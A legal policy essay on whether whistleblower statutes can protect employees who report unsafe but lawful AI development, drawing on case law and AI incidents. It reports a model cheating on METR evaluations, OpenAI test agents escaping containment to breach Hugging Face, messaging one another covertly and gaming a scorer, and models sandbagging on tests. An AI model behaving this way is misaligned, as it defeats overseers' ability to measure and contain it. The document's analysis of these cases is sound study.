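# Can the law define unsafe AI development well enough to protect whistleblowers?

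## What a whistleblower must prove, and where "unsafe" matters

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers from punishing workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. In most American states, these laws cover reports of conduct that another law already prohibits, such as fraud or theft. But employees at companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) may learn of a practice that could hurt many people yet breaks no law. Whether the employer may fire someone for reporting it depends on how the law defines the reports it protects.

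On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James invited workers across the AI industry to report "unsafe or illegal practices", according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (FingerLakes1.com, 2026). The news site reported that her alert directed workers to a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, and that it named no company or investigation. *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (Gurrieri, 2026) quoted the word "dangerous" from the alert.

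James had statutes to cite for illegal practices. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety measures and report safety incidents quickly. The state's SHIELD Act requires reasonable data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers hacking. Neither the press report nor the law-firm note that Mondaq published on the alert defines unsafe practices that are not illegal.

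These statutes set companies' duties and so determine what James may sue over. Whether a company may dismiss the engineer who wrote to her is a separate question. The note on Mondaq warns employers that any adverse action against a worker who has filed a complaint, or may be considering one, carries significant legal risk, but it does not identify the law that creates this risk when the complaint is only about danger. The invitation was serious. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes a new unit, announced on 17 November 2026, that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. A worker deciding whether to write to that office would want to know which law defines "unsafe".

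### Employment at will

Most private employment in the United States is "at will", which means either side may end it at any time. The employer needs no reason, but it may not act for a reason that a contract, statute or court-made rule forbids. Whistleblower laws create such exceptions by forbidding *retaliation*, meaning dismissal, demotion, threats or other adverse treatment because of a *protected disclosure*. A disclosure is protected when its content, its recipient and the belief behind it all meet the law's conditions.

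*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), justifies whistleblower protections on the ground that the public's interest in having its laws enforced warrants some interference with freedom of contract. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, but particular statutes cover railway workers, food-industry workers and people who file workplace safety complaints. State statutes protect some of the others. Courts also apply a doctrine that varies by state and usually forbids at least firing someone in violation of a clearly established public policy. LawAI considers that doctrine a poor guide for anyone deciding whether to speak, since even a lawyer often cannot predict how a court will apply it to a particular case.

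### The steps of a claim

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report securities fraud and related offences, is a convenient model. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under Section 806* (2020) requires a complainant to put forward facts about a protected activity, the employer's knowledge or suspicion of it, an adverse action, and circumstances suggesting that the activity contributed to the action. The employer can still defeat the claim by proving that it would have taken the same action anyway. Statutes on nuclear and railway safety use similar burdens of proof, as does California law.

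Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report conduct they reasonably believe violates one of the fraud statutes it lists, a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or federal law on shareholder fraud. They are protected even if that belief turns out to be wrong. They must report to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate.

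In California, the report also doesn't have to tell the listener anything new. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* (Justice Liu, 2023), a bartender complained to a nightclub's owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. A lower court held that she had "disclosed" nothing, because the owner already knew about the wages. The California Supreme Court disagreed, holding that calling attention to a violation is a disclosure even if the listener already knows of it or committed it. This matters in a laboratory, where the manager who hears an objection has often read the same test results.

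**Knowledge.** An employer cannot retaliate for a report that it neither knows of nor suspects. Anonymity therefore makes retaliation less likely, but harder to prove if it happens. California's statute eases this problem of proof a little by also covering an employer that acts because it believes an employee has disclosed something or may do so.

**Adverse action.** Dismissal is the plain case. The federal rules also list demotion, suspension, threats, harassment, blacklisting and discipline.

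The disclosure need only have been a **contributing factor** in the employer's decision, meaning that it played some part. Justice Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, explained what this means for an employee with a mixed record. Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint products in Lowe's home improvement stores. He often missed his sales targets, his performance scores had fallen, and in spring 2017 the company put him on an improvement plan. That same spring, he said, his supervisor ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had requested, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson made two anonymous complaints to the ethics hotline and told the supervisor directly that he would not take part. The company investigated and stopped the practice, but left the supervisor in charge of him. Some months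 later, the supervisor and his manager recommended dismissing Lawson, and he lost his job.

The trial court applied a test from discrimination law, which requires an employee to show that the employer's stated reason is a pretext. Lawson lost because he could not show this. The California Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test. Even if poor performance was a genuine reason, an employee meets his burden by showing that retaliation was also a reason. The company objected that weak claims would now reach trial. Kruger replied that employers can raise their defence before trial, and that objections to the standard should go to the legislature, which set it.

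The U.S. Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about Sarbanes-Oxley in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). Trevor Murray, a research strategist, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew reports that he had to certify as independent. The bank dismissed him shortly afterwards, although he had recently received a strong review. An appeal court threw out his jury verdict and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, ruling that an employee must prove that the report contributed to the dismissal but need not prove animosity. The California opinion says that liability does require retaliatory intent, so the two courts use the word "intent" differently, but neither requires proof that the employer's other reasons were false.

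How much proof the employee needs depends on the stage of the case. A federal investigator can begin by inferring that the report contributed to the employer's action, for instance because a dismissal soon followed it. At the hearing, the employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed, according to a decision summarised in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)*.

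**Same-action defence.** The burden then passes to the employer, which must meet a higher standard of proof. It must show by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have taken the same step without the disclosure. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the standard jury instruction, adds that the employer must have been ready to act "anyway at that time", so showing that it would have dismissed the worker a year later is not enough. Much litigation depends on this dispute over the real reason for a dismissal.

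The last four steps do not depend on what "unsafe" means. Suppose Lawson had worked for an AI developer, and his supervisor had told him to help release a model that a test had shown to be dangerous. If he had complained to the same hotline, refused the same supervisor and lost his job on the same recommendation, the evidence of knowledge, dismissal and causation would be the same. But the courts in the paint case reached the question of causation because Lawson had reported an alleged fraud, and a report of fraud qualifies for protection. A report of a dangerous release might not, in which case his claim would fail before a court considered why the company dismissed him.

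### What the law can ask the employee to report

A legislature can define that step in several ways. A *violation-based test* protects reports that the employer has breached a law, regulation or binding commitment. Employees and employers can both consult the text of the rule, but the test leaves out anything lawmakers have not yet addressed. A *danger-based test* protects reports of a serious danger to the public, whether or not any law is broken. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill still before Congress in November 2026, would apply a danger-based test to AI companies. California's SB 53 also protects reports of danger at frontier developers, but the danger must be catastrophic.

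The law can also use a company's own commitments as the standard. If a developer publishes the tests it will run before a release and then skips them, an employee can show that it broke its commitment without having to show that the model is dangerous. The RAISE Act will put more of these commitments on the public record, but companies will decide how strict they are unless the law sets a minimum.

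### California Labor Code section 1102.5

LawAI calls section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing whistleblower law for employees of frontier AI companies, most of which have their headquarters in the state. The text published by FindLaw protects an employee who reports to a government agency, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. It applies even when reporting is part of the employee's job, which matters for safety staff employed to find faults. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would result in a violation. An employer that retaliates is liable for a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, in addition to other remedies, and the court may award the employee's legal fees.

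The section covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking. The employee must have reasonable cause to think that what they report shows a breach of a statute, state or federal, or of a rule or regulation at any level of government. The legislature has widened the section repeatedly since 1984, when it covered only reports to government. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals it added a civil penalty and protection for refusals, and in 2013 it extended protection to reports made inside the company. None of the amendments that Liu recounts removed the requirement of a suspected violation of law.

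LawAI illustrates the consequence with a hypothetical. Internal tests show that a model, after a little "jailbreaking" (prompting designed to get around its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests reports the results to the government through the proper channels. Section 1102.5 does not protect that employee unless the release broke a law or regulation.

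In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) base a second example on a real event. An OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They argue that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and told a government body. They advocate for a federal statute, but the timing problem is real. Once a system has entered someone else's computers, a hacking statute may well apply. Before that there is only a risk, so a test that requires a violation is least likely to cover a warning when the warning would be most useful.

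Other states mostly share this limit. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes general state laws that may protect a whistleblower if the reported conduct violates another state law. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception, but Illinois is another. LawAI quotes an Illinois statute that covers substantial and specific dangers to employees or to public health or safety.

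Trade secret law leaves employees more exposed. Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets, which may well include test results or details of a model. Federal law grants immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a *suspected violation of law*. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may therefore lack protection against dismissal and also face a lawsuit over the documents that show the danger.

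### The "Right to Warn" letter

The public learned of this gap in 2024 through a dispute about OpenAI's contracts. The company had required departing employees to sign broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or give up equity they had already earned. According to LawAI, the terms would have barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, even using facts already public. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million of equity at risk. After press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the provisions from future contracts.

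In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter entitled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also complained about whistleblower law. As Sayidali and colleagues summarise it, ordinary statutes protect people who report violations, but the risks the signatories feared "weren't illegal yet".

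A company can fix the contractual problem by deleting a clause, as OpenAI said it would, but this doesn't change what the statute covers. Employees are still under pressure to find a violation to report. The OpenAI employees felt that pressure, and their lawyers argued in a letter to the SEC that the agreements breached securities laws and the SEC's own rules. This was a sensible use of the available law, but because the complaint was about the agreements, it gave the SEC no reason to examine whether any model was dangerous.

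### The sceptical argument

The obvious remedy is to protect reports of "unsafe AI development" as such. A sceptic can answer with an argument in four steps:

1. Whistleblower protection needs an object that the law can identify.
2. "Unsafe AI development" has no agreed meaning.
3. Employees therefore cannot know when the law protects them, and employers cannot know which reports they may not punish.
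4. So "unsafe AI development" cannot ground legal protection.

Case law supports the demand for an identifiable object. Lawson could point to a fraud and the bartender to unpaid wages, and a court could compare each complaint with a body of rules. James's alert gives some support to the claim about meaning. The risks she cited ranged from cybersecurity to the economy, and "unsafe" must cover both, as well as a model that helps to make weapons. People who agree that all of these matter may still disagree about how likely or how large a harm must be before a company should stop.

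Uncertainty would also hurt both employees and employers. An employee has to decide whether to report long before a court rules, with a salary and perhaps equity at stake. Lawson lost his job in 2017, and the California Supreme Court didn't settle which test applied to his claim until 2022. An employer that guesses wrong about whether a report is protected pays damages and penalties. An employer that fears guessing wrong may keep a bad employee, or may discourage written complaints so that fewer can be used against it later.

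The step in the sceptic's argument most open to challenge is the inference that, because "unsafe" has no agreed meaning, employees and employers cannot know what it covers. Legislatures often define a term for a single statute without waiting for experts to agree, and people can use a definition while still disputing whether it is the right one. Existing law also requires the employee to have only reasonable cause for belief, not certainty. How far these two points answer the sceptic depends on how the definition is worded. A test engineer with a worrying result and a manager who wants to dismiss that engineer would both have to be able to apply it before a court has ruled.

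## Why unsafe AI development is hard to specify

A test engineer or manager can't apply a legal definition of "unsafe" without knowing what the word describes. Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, risk and harm, which people conflate in everyday speech. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) follows an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, in defining a *hazard* as a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Harm* is the death, injury or damage that occurs.

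A model that can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen is a hazard as soon as its training ends. The risk depends on who can use the model, whether its safeguards work and whether a user could carry out the instructions. Harm occurs only if people fall ill. A better filter lowers the risk and a poorly guarded server raises it, but the hazard stays the same in both cases. An employee who calls this model dangerous and a manager who replies that nobody has been hurt may both be right, because the employee means risk and the manager means harm.

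### Dangerous models and careless practices

"Unsafe" can also describe either the model or the way a company builds and releases it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. But many complaints that employees might make are about a company's conduct, such as skipping a test, storing a model where thieves could reach it, or releasing it against the advice of the company's own safety staff. A company that does these things may still, by luck, produce a harmless model, while one that does everything carefully may produce a model that can help to make a weapon.

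Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety researchers have paid too much attention to the finished model. They object to calling a model safe to release on the grounds that testers found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft makers argue that a plane is safe by pointing to engineering decisions throughout its design, rather than to the absence of crashes during testing. Tests such as firing birds at propellers are one step among many. On this view, a company that skips a step loses part of its grounds for calling the model safe, even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

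As with a broken commitment, it is usually easier to prove that a company skipped a test than that its model is dangerous, because a schedule and test records can show that the test was not run. But a test counts as skipped only if the company or a regulator had already decided that it should be run. Otherwise, an employee who complains of inadequate testing is again making a judgement about risk.

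### The harm has not happened yet

Before anyone is hurt, the evidence for a warning can only be about probabilities, and later events may not show whether the warning was right. If an engineer correctly puts the chance of a disaster at one in ten, nine times out of ten there will be no disaster, and the engineer will look like an alarmist.

Defining risk as probability multiplied by severity also gives odd results at the extremes. A one-in-10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths counts the same as ten certain deaths, though few people would treat the two alike. Feakins and colleagues point out that if the possible harm is the end of humanity, even a negligible probability makes the risk look infinite. A law that protected reports of *any* chance of catastrophe could therefore cover reports about almost every advanced model.

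Other industries have the same problem. A nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radiological spill, and its engineers have to act on that risk before a spill happens.

### Nobody has agreed how much risk is acceptable

No industrial plant or AI model is free of risk, so someone has to decide how much to accept. Feakins and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that a training method could cut the risk of "scheming" from over 10% to under 1%. A scheming model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The experiment cannot show whether under 1% is low enough. British safety regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company may stop reducing it when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. This standard sets out what the company must weigh,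 but someone must still judge what is disproportionate.

In nuclear power, regulators help decide whether a risk is acceptable, but AI developers largely make that decision alone. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision before a release.

The companies also use different scales. In the safety frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI's "High" level required safeguards and security controls, while Meta's "High" level meant the model should not be released. An engineer who reported the release of a "high-risk model" would therefore be describing permitted conduct at OpenAI but forbidden conduct at Meta. Some developers also judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. By that measure, a model that is too dangerous to release may become acceptable once a competitor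 releases a similar one.

### One test result can support several conclusions

Developers rely on tests to estimate these risks. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), such assessments determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars. Some developers report that their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" level of risk, for instance from systems' ability to find and exploit software flaws. An employee may read that as a warning, while a manager may answer that the evaluations have not shown the risk to be high.

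Even a numerical result can leave this kind of room for argument. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explained, METR sets a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. It then calculates the length of task that the model can complete half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in this way. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that set out the expected answer. METR got very different results depending on how it scored the cheating:

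| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same evaluation. The interval around the middle estimate extends beyond five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. An employee who feared that the model could soon do AI research unaided could accurately cite 270 hours from the evaluation, and a manager who disagreed could just as accurately cite 11.3 hours.

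METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So experts can assess a model when a measurement fails, but they have to draw on other evidence, and here some of that evidence came from the developer. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions after the company's review.

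The cheating could be interpreted in more than one way. METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also detect worse tendencies. But METR also said that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, since it might have learned to hide them. If so, a test that found no misbehaviour would not settle a dispute between an employee and a manager either.

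Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in some experiments models have performed below their true ability. Testers with limited access or time also miss faults, so finding no danger does not show that the danger is small. Products in older safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances that an AI model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

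### Good practice changes within months

Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. One of their examples is using training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model, to decide which models need stricter management. Developers can now also improve a model's performance by giving it more computing power when it answers a question, so a threshold based on training compute alone may miss some of the models it was meant to catch.

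Companies' own standards also change quickly. In 2025, several developers added sections to their safety frameworks on harmful manipulation, models that act against their developers' intentions, and models that copy themselves without human help. If an employee at one of these companies had complained in 2024 that it was not testing for manipulation, the company could have answered that its framework did not mention the subject. A year later, the employee could have quoted the framework to support the same complaint.

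A legislature could list the required tests in a statute, but the list would soon be out of date. Feakins and colleagues warn against turning safety arguments into rigid standards, because engineers are supposed to revise those arguments for as long as a system is in use. The speed of change is a much greater problem for AI than for older industries, which also revise their methods but start from a more settled base. Britain's nuclear industry, for example, formally introduced the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, in 1965.

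### Qualified experts disagree

Feakins and colleagues come from safety assurance, the discipline that deals with systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants. They spend much of their paper arguing with alignment researchers, who study how to make AI models act as people intend. Alignment researchers have borrowed the safety case from safety assurance, but the two groups disagree about what it should contain.

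Researchers disagree about which dangers count. In an influential framework for AI safety cases, Clymer and colleagues concentrate on disasters that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known fault, such as training a model towards a badly specified goal, would then become a hazard only when the likely damage reaches billions, and who would decide.

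Experts also disagree about when to rely on evidence about a company's culture. Feakins and colleagues think this evidence matters more as systems become more capable and harder to understand, and they read Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute as implying that it matters only for less capable systems. This affects what a whistleblower can usefully report. If managers routinely ignore their safety staff, an expert who holds the first view would treat that as evidence of danger, while an expert who holds the second might ask to see the model's test results.

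Engineers in older industries also disagree about safety, and have long had reservations about safety integrity levels, which set targets for how much a system must reduce a risk. But a carmaker can still consult ISO 26262, the international standard that defines such levels for vehicles. Frontier AI has no industry standard of similar standing, so two experts who disagree about a model's safety have no common text to consult.

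### Case A: a model that helps to make a weapon

A definition has to classify particular cases, which combine the difficulties above in different ways. In Case A, a hypothetical from LawAI, a company releases a model that, once jailbroken, helps with a biological weapon. The company and the employee who worked on the tests know this before the release. The public does not, and nobody has yet used the model in an attack.

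LawAI also describes a variant in which the model helps with conventional explosives and their use in terrorist attacks. The company conceals the result and makes false public statements about its tests. Such an attack could kill many people, but far fewer than an epidemic could, so the variant shows whether a definition covers serious danger or only catastrophe. It also adds false statements, which a law might treat separately from the danger.

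Real test results are rarely this clear. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models before release because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is much weaker evidence than a test showing that the models would help. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes in its summary of the same work that the increase in real-world risk remains uncertain because such weapons are difficult to produce. In a real version of Case A, the employee and the company would probably agree on what the model had written during the test. They would disagree about whether a novice could use it and whether the safeguards would stop people from obtaining it.

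### Case B: the break-in at Hugging Face

In Case B, which is real, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that the test measured how well its models could attack computer systems. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the safeguards it uses in public products. It relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

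Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, uses OpenAI's later technical report to describe who knew what. The activity that led to the break-in began in May, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert followed on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the first contact to 16 July. He says OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face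 to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. For whistleblower law, it matters whether any employee understood those signals at the time. The agents had left one another messages for months before the attack, and OpenAI found that this unintended communication rose sharply during training. An employee who noticed it in June could have reported a hazard, but not a break-in or a victim.

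The agents compromised Hugging Face's platform, and OpenAI found in its review that they had also gained access to four accounts on other services. This harm was far less severe than mass casualties.

The agents' goal is less certain. OpenAI first said they were looking for the solutions to their test. It later asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to investigate. The two groups found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much the instructions contributed to the attack.

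People who know the facts well also disagree about what they mean. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw no malicious intent by OpenAI and thought the incident supported giving every defender broad access to AI. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. In June, METR had found OpenAI's ability to catch misbehaviour reassuring. The incident weakens that reassurance, since OpenAI did not know about the break-in for about a week. It does not refute METR's view, because METR had praised OpenAI's monitoring of models in internal use and this attack began in an evaluation.

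### Case C: a chatbot that fosters dependence and delusions

Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the blog OnLabor, imagines an employee who had disclosed early on that some AI models can lead users to become emotionally attached and can contribute to psychotic episodes. In Case C, an employee finds this pattern in the company's records of conversations with many users and tells managers, who leave the chatbot as it is. No single conversation looks like a disaster. The users don't know that others are having the same experience, and outside researchers cannot see the records.

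Gantt treats the connection as something "we now know", but Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on mental health as mixed, with few studies that follow users over time and little access to real conversations. But they also report a study that makes the employee's concern plausible. When researchers trained models to sound warm or empathetic, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, confirming false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. These models scored about as well as more reliable ones on standard benchmarks, so a company could run those benchmarks and miss the problem.

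The company and the employee might therefore agree that some users became delusional but disagree about the cause. A person who is already unwell may seek out a chatbot, and the records alone may not show whether the chatbot made the illness worse. They might also disagree about whether such delusions are a safety matter. Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with physical and environmental harm, and Feakins and colleagues describe psychological harm as a more recent and partial addition.

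### Case D: safety testing cut short

Case D is OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o in 2024. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin, 2025) lists the company's "rushed testing protocols" for the model among the concerns employees took to the press. Luskin, a technology policy researcher at Princeton, uses the example to argue that the law should protect people who report their employer for not following its own safety procedures.

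Just before the launch, the employees and the managers who set the launch date knew how much time there was for testing. The public didn't know the timetable or what the testers thought of it, and nobody had traced any injury to the shortened tests. The employees could report that testing had been shortened, but they could not say that the model was dangerous, because they would have needed longer testing to find out.

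The word "rushed" is open to dispute. It may mean that the company skipped tests its own rules required, or that the staff completed every test but faster than they thought wise. Internal records could prove that tests were skipped. Whether the staff worked too fast depends on how much testing is enough, and a manager could reply that the team had finished its work and found no reason to delay.

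## Danger to the public as the legal test

The employees in Case D distrusted a test schedule but could not point to a broken law or a dangerous model. To be protected, people with no violation to report need a legal test based on danger. In the United States, most such tests use the phrase "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

The test of danger to the public comes from federal employment law. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects government employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of such a danger. It also covers evidence of lawbreaking, abuse of authority, gross mismanagement and gross waste of public money.

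The words "substantial" and "specific" exclude many complaints. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), Judge Prost of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit quoted a 1978 Senate report that explained the wording with two examples. Under that explanation, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is protected, but an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complains that the agency is not doing enough for the environment is not. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, has also excluded any "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril".

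### What Teresa Chambers could and could not say

Teresa Chambers was chief of the U.S. Park Police, which patrols federal parks, monuments and parkways around Washington. In late 2003, after the White House budget office declined to seek more money for her force, she told a newspaper reporter and a congressional staff member that she had too few officers and that the public was less safe as a result. Her supervisor put her on leave three days after the article appeared. The Interior Department dismissed her in July 2004.

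The Board at first rejected her claim, reasoning that she was disagreeing with a policy about which reasonable people could differ. In 2008 the Federal Circuit held that this standard applies to claims of gross mismanagement and that the Board should not have applied it to a claim of danger. A budget decision may be defensible as policy and still put people at risk, and an employee may report that risk. An AI company would probably make a similar objection to an employee who opposed a release, arguing that management decides launch dates. Under the court's reasoning, that objection would not be enough to defeat a claim about danger.

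The court then named three factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific: how likely the harm is, how soon it may occur, and how serious its consequences would be. Likelihood and timing bear on whether the danger is specific, and the consequences on whether it is substantial. In a second ruling, *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit noted that employees in earlier cases had succeeded when they described either harm that had already happened or detailed circumstances that made harm likely soon. The court applied these precedents to one of Chambers's statements about safety and to a budget figure. The Merit Systems Protection Board sorted most of the remaining statements in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011).

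| What Chambers disclosed | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents had risen on a parkway that often had two officers instead of the recommended four | Yes | The harm had already occurred, and she identified its cause |
| Drug dealers were taking over smaller parks after patrols moved to the monuments | Yes | The harm had already occurred |
| With two officers on duty, police had to ignore drunk drivers on another parkway | Yes | The danger already existed and had a specific cause |
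| Officers were working 12-hour shifts with few breaks | No | She gave no example of harm that had resulted |
| Her "greatest fear" was that a visitor or employee would be hurt or killed | No | Too vague, with nothing specific to support it |
| Understaffing would "almost surely" cost a life or a national monument | No | Too speculative |
| She had asked for $8 million more for the next year | No | The figure did not itself concern safety |

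The statements that passed describe something already happening and identify its cause. The Board rejected her gravest warnings without finding them wrong. It accepted that deaths could reasonably be predicted at some level of staffing, but held that she had given no reason to think her force had reached it. A Washington Post column objected that taxpayers would have been more interested in the unprotected warning about deaths and monuments than in the protected one about drunk drivers.

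Chambers still got her job back, with back pay and legal fees that her lawyers put at about $2 million. The department had combined several of her remarks on security into one misconduct charge, and the Federal Circuit held that the whole charge failed because one remark was protected. On this reasoning, an AI employee who reports a concrete test result along with wider fears would keep protection for the result. The Board even protected general remarks, such as "declining safety in parks", where they summarised specific ones. But a separate charge over the budget figure stood. An engineer who adds confidential details that the warning does not need takes the same risk.

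Chambers waited more than six years after her dismissal to learn which of her statements the law protected. In 2009 two Board members considered the same remarks to the newspaper, and one found several of them protected while the other found none. Employees now have better guidance than she had, because the results show that a disclosure should say what is happening, where, and what is causing it. This guidance is clearest for harm already under way, but most warnings about AI models concern harm that has not begun.

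### Unlikely disasters

The Federal Circuit wrote that a disclosure should not be protected if harm could result only under "speculative or improbable conditions". It made no exception for very severe harm, whereas engineers multiply probability by severity. Taken literally, the court's test would protect a report about traffic accidents but not a report of a one-in-100 chance of a million deaths.

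The decided cases are hard to reconcile with such a literal reading. A reactor with a weak cooling system may run for years without an accident, yet the Senate committee thought the engineer's report deserved protection. In *Johnston v. Merit Systems* (2008), a safety manager at the agency that transports nuclear weapons objected to a plan to take safety duties away from trained managers like her. No weapon had been damaged or lost. An administrative judge dismissed her appeal because she had identified no substantial and specific danger. The Federal Circuit reversed, though it settled only that the Board had power to hear her case. Courthouse News quoted Judge Mayer as saying that few areas are "more fraught with potential peril" than moving nuclear weapons. Mayer had dissented in *Chambers* earlier that year because he would have rejected Chambers's claim outright. In an older case that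 the Federal Circuit summarised in 2010, the Board protected a designer of body armour who reported that soldiers would face much stronger mines than the ones he had been told to design for.

In each of these decisions, the employee had identified a defect in a particular system and could explain how it would lead to injury. None of the decisions depended on a calculated probability of disaster. "Likelihood" therefore seems to mean how directly harm would follow from the defect once something ordinary went wrong, such as a pump failing or someone stepping on a mine. This reading is inferred from the outcomes, since the court has not announced it as a rule, and a company's lawyers would quote the sentence about improbable conditions against it.

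### New York, Illinois and the United Kingdom

Until January 2022, New York's Labor Law section 740 protected employees only if they reported a violation of law that also created a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since the amendment, a reasonable belief that there is either a violation or such a danger is enough. In Case A, where the release of the model broke no law, the older version would not have protected the engineer, and protection under the current version depends on whether the danger was substantial and specific.

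This fills part of the gap in the New York attorney general's invitation to report "unsafe" practices, at least for people who work in that state. But Section 740 usually requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body. One exception is for an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, so an engineer who relies on it to write straight to the attorney general has to judge that the danger is imminent as well as serious.

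Illinois made a similar change that took effect in January 2025. Its Whistleblower Act had covered violations of state or federal law, and now also covers activity that an employee believes in good faith to pose a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Both states borrowed the federal phrase, but federal rulings do not bind state courts interpreting state statutes. A New York judge could give more weight to the gravity of a harm than the Federal Circuit did.

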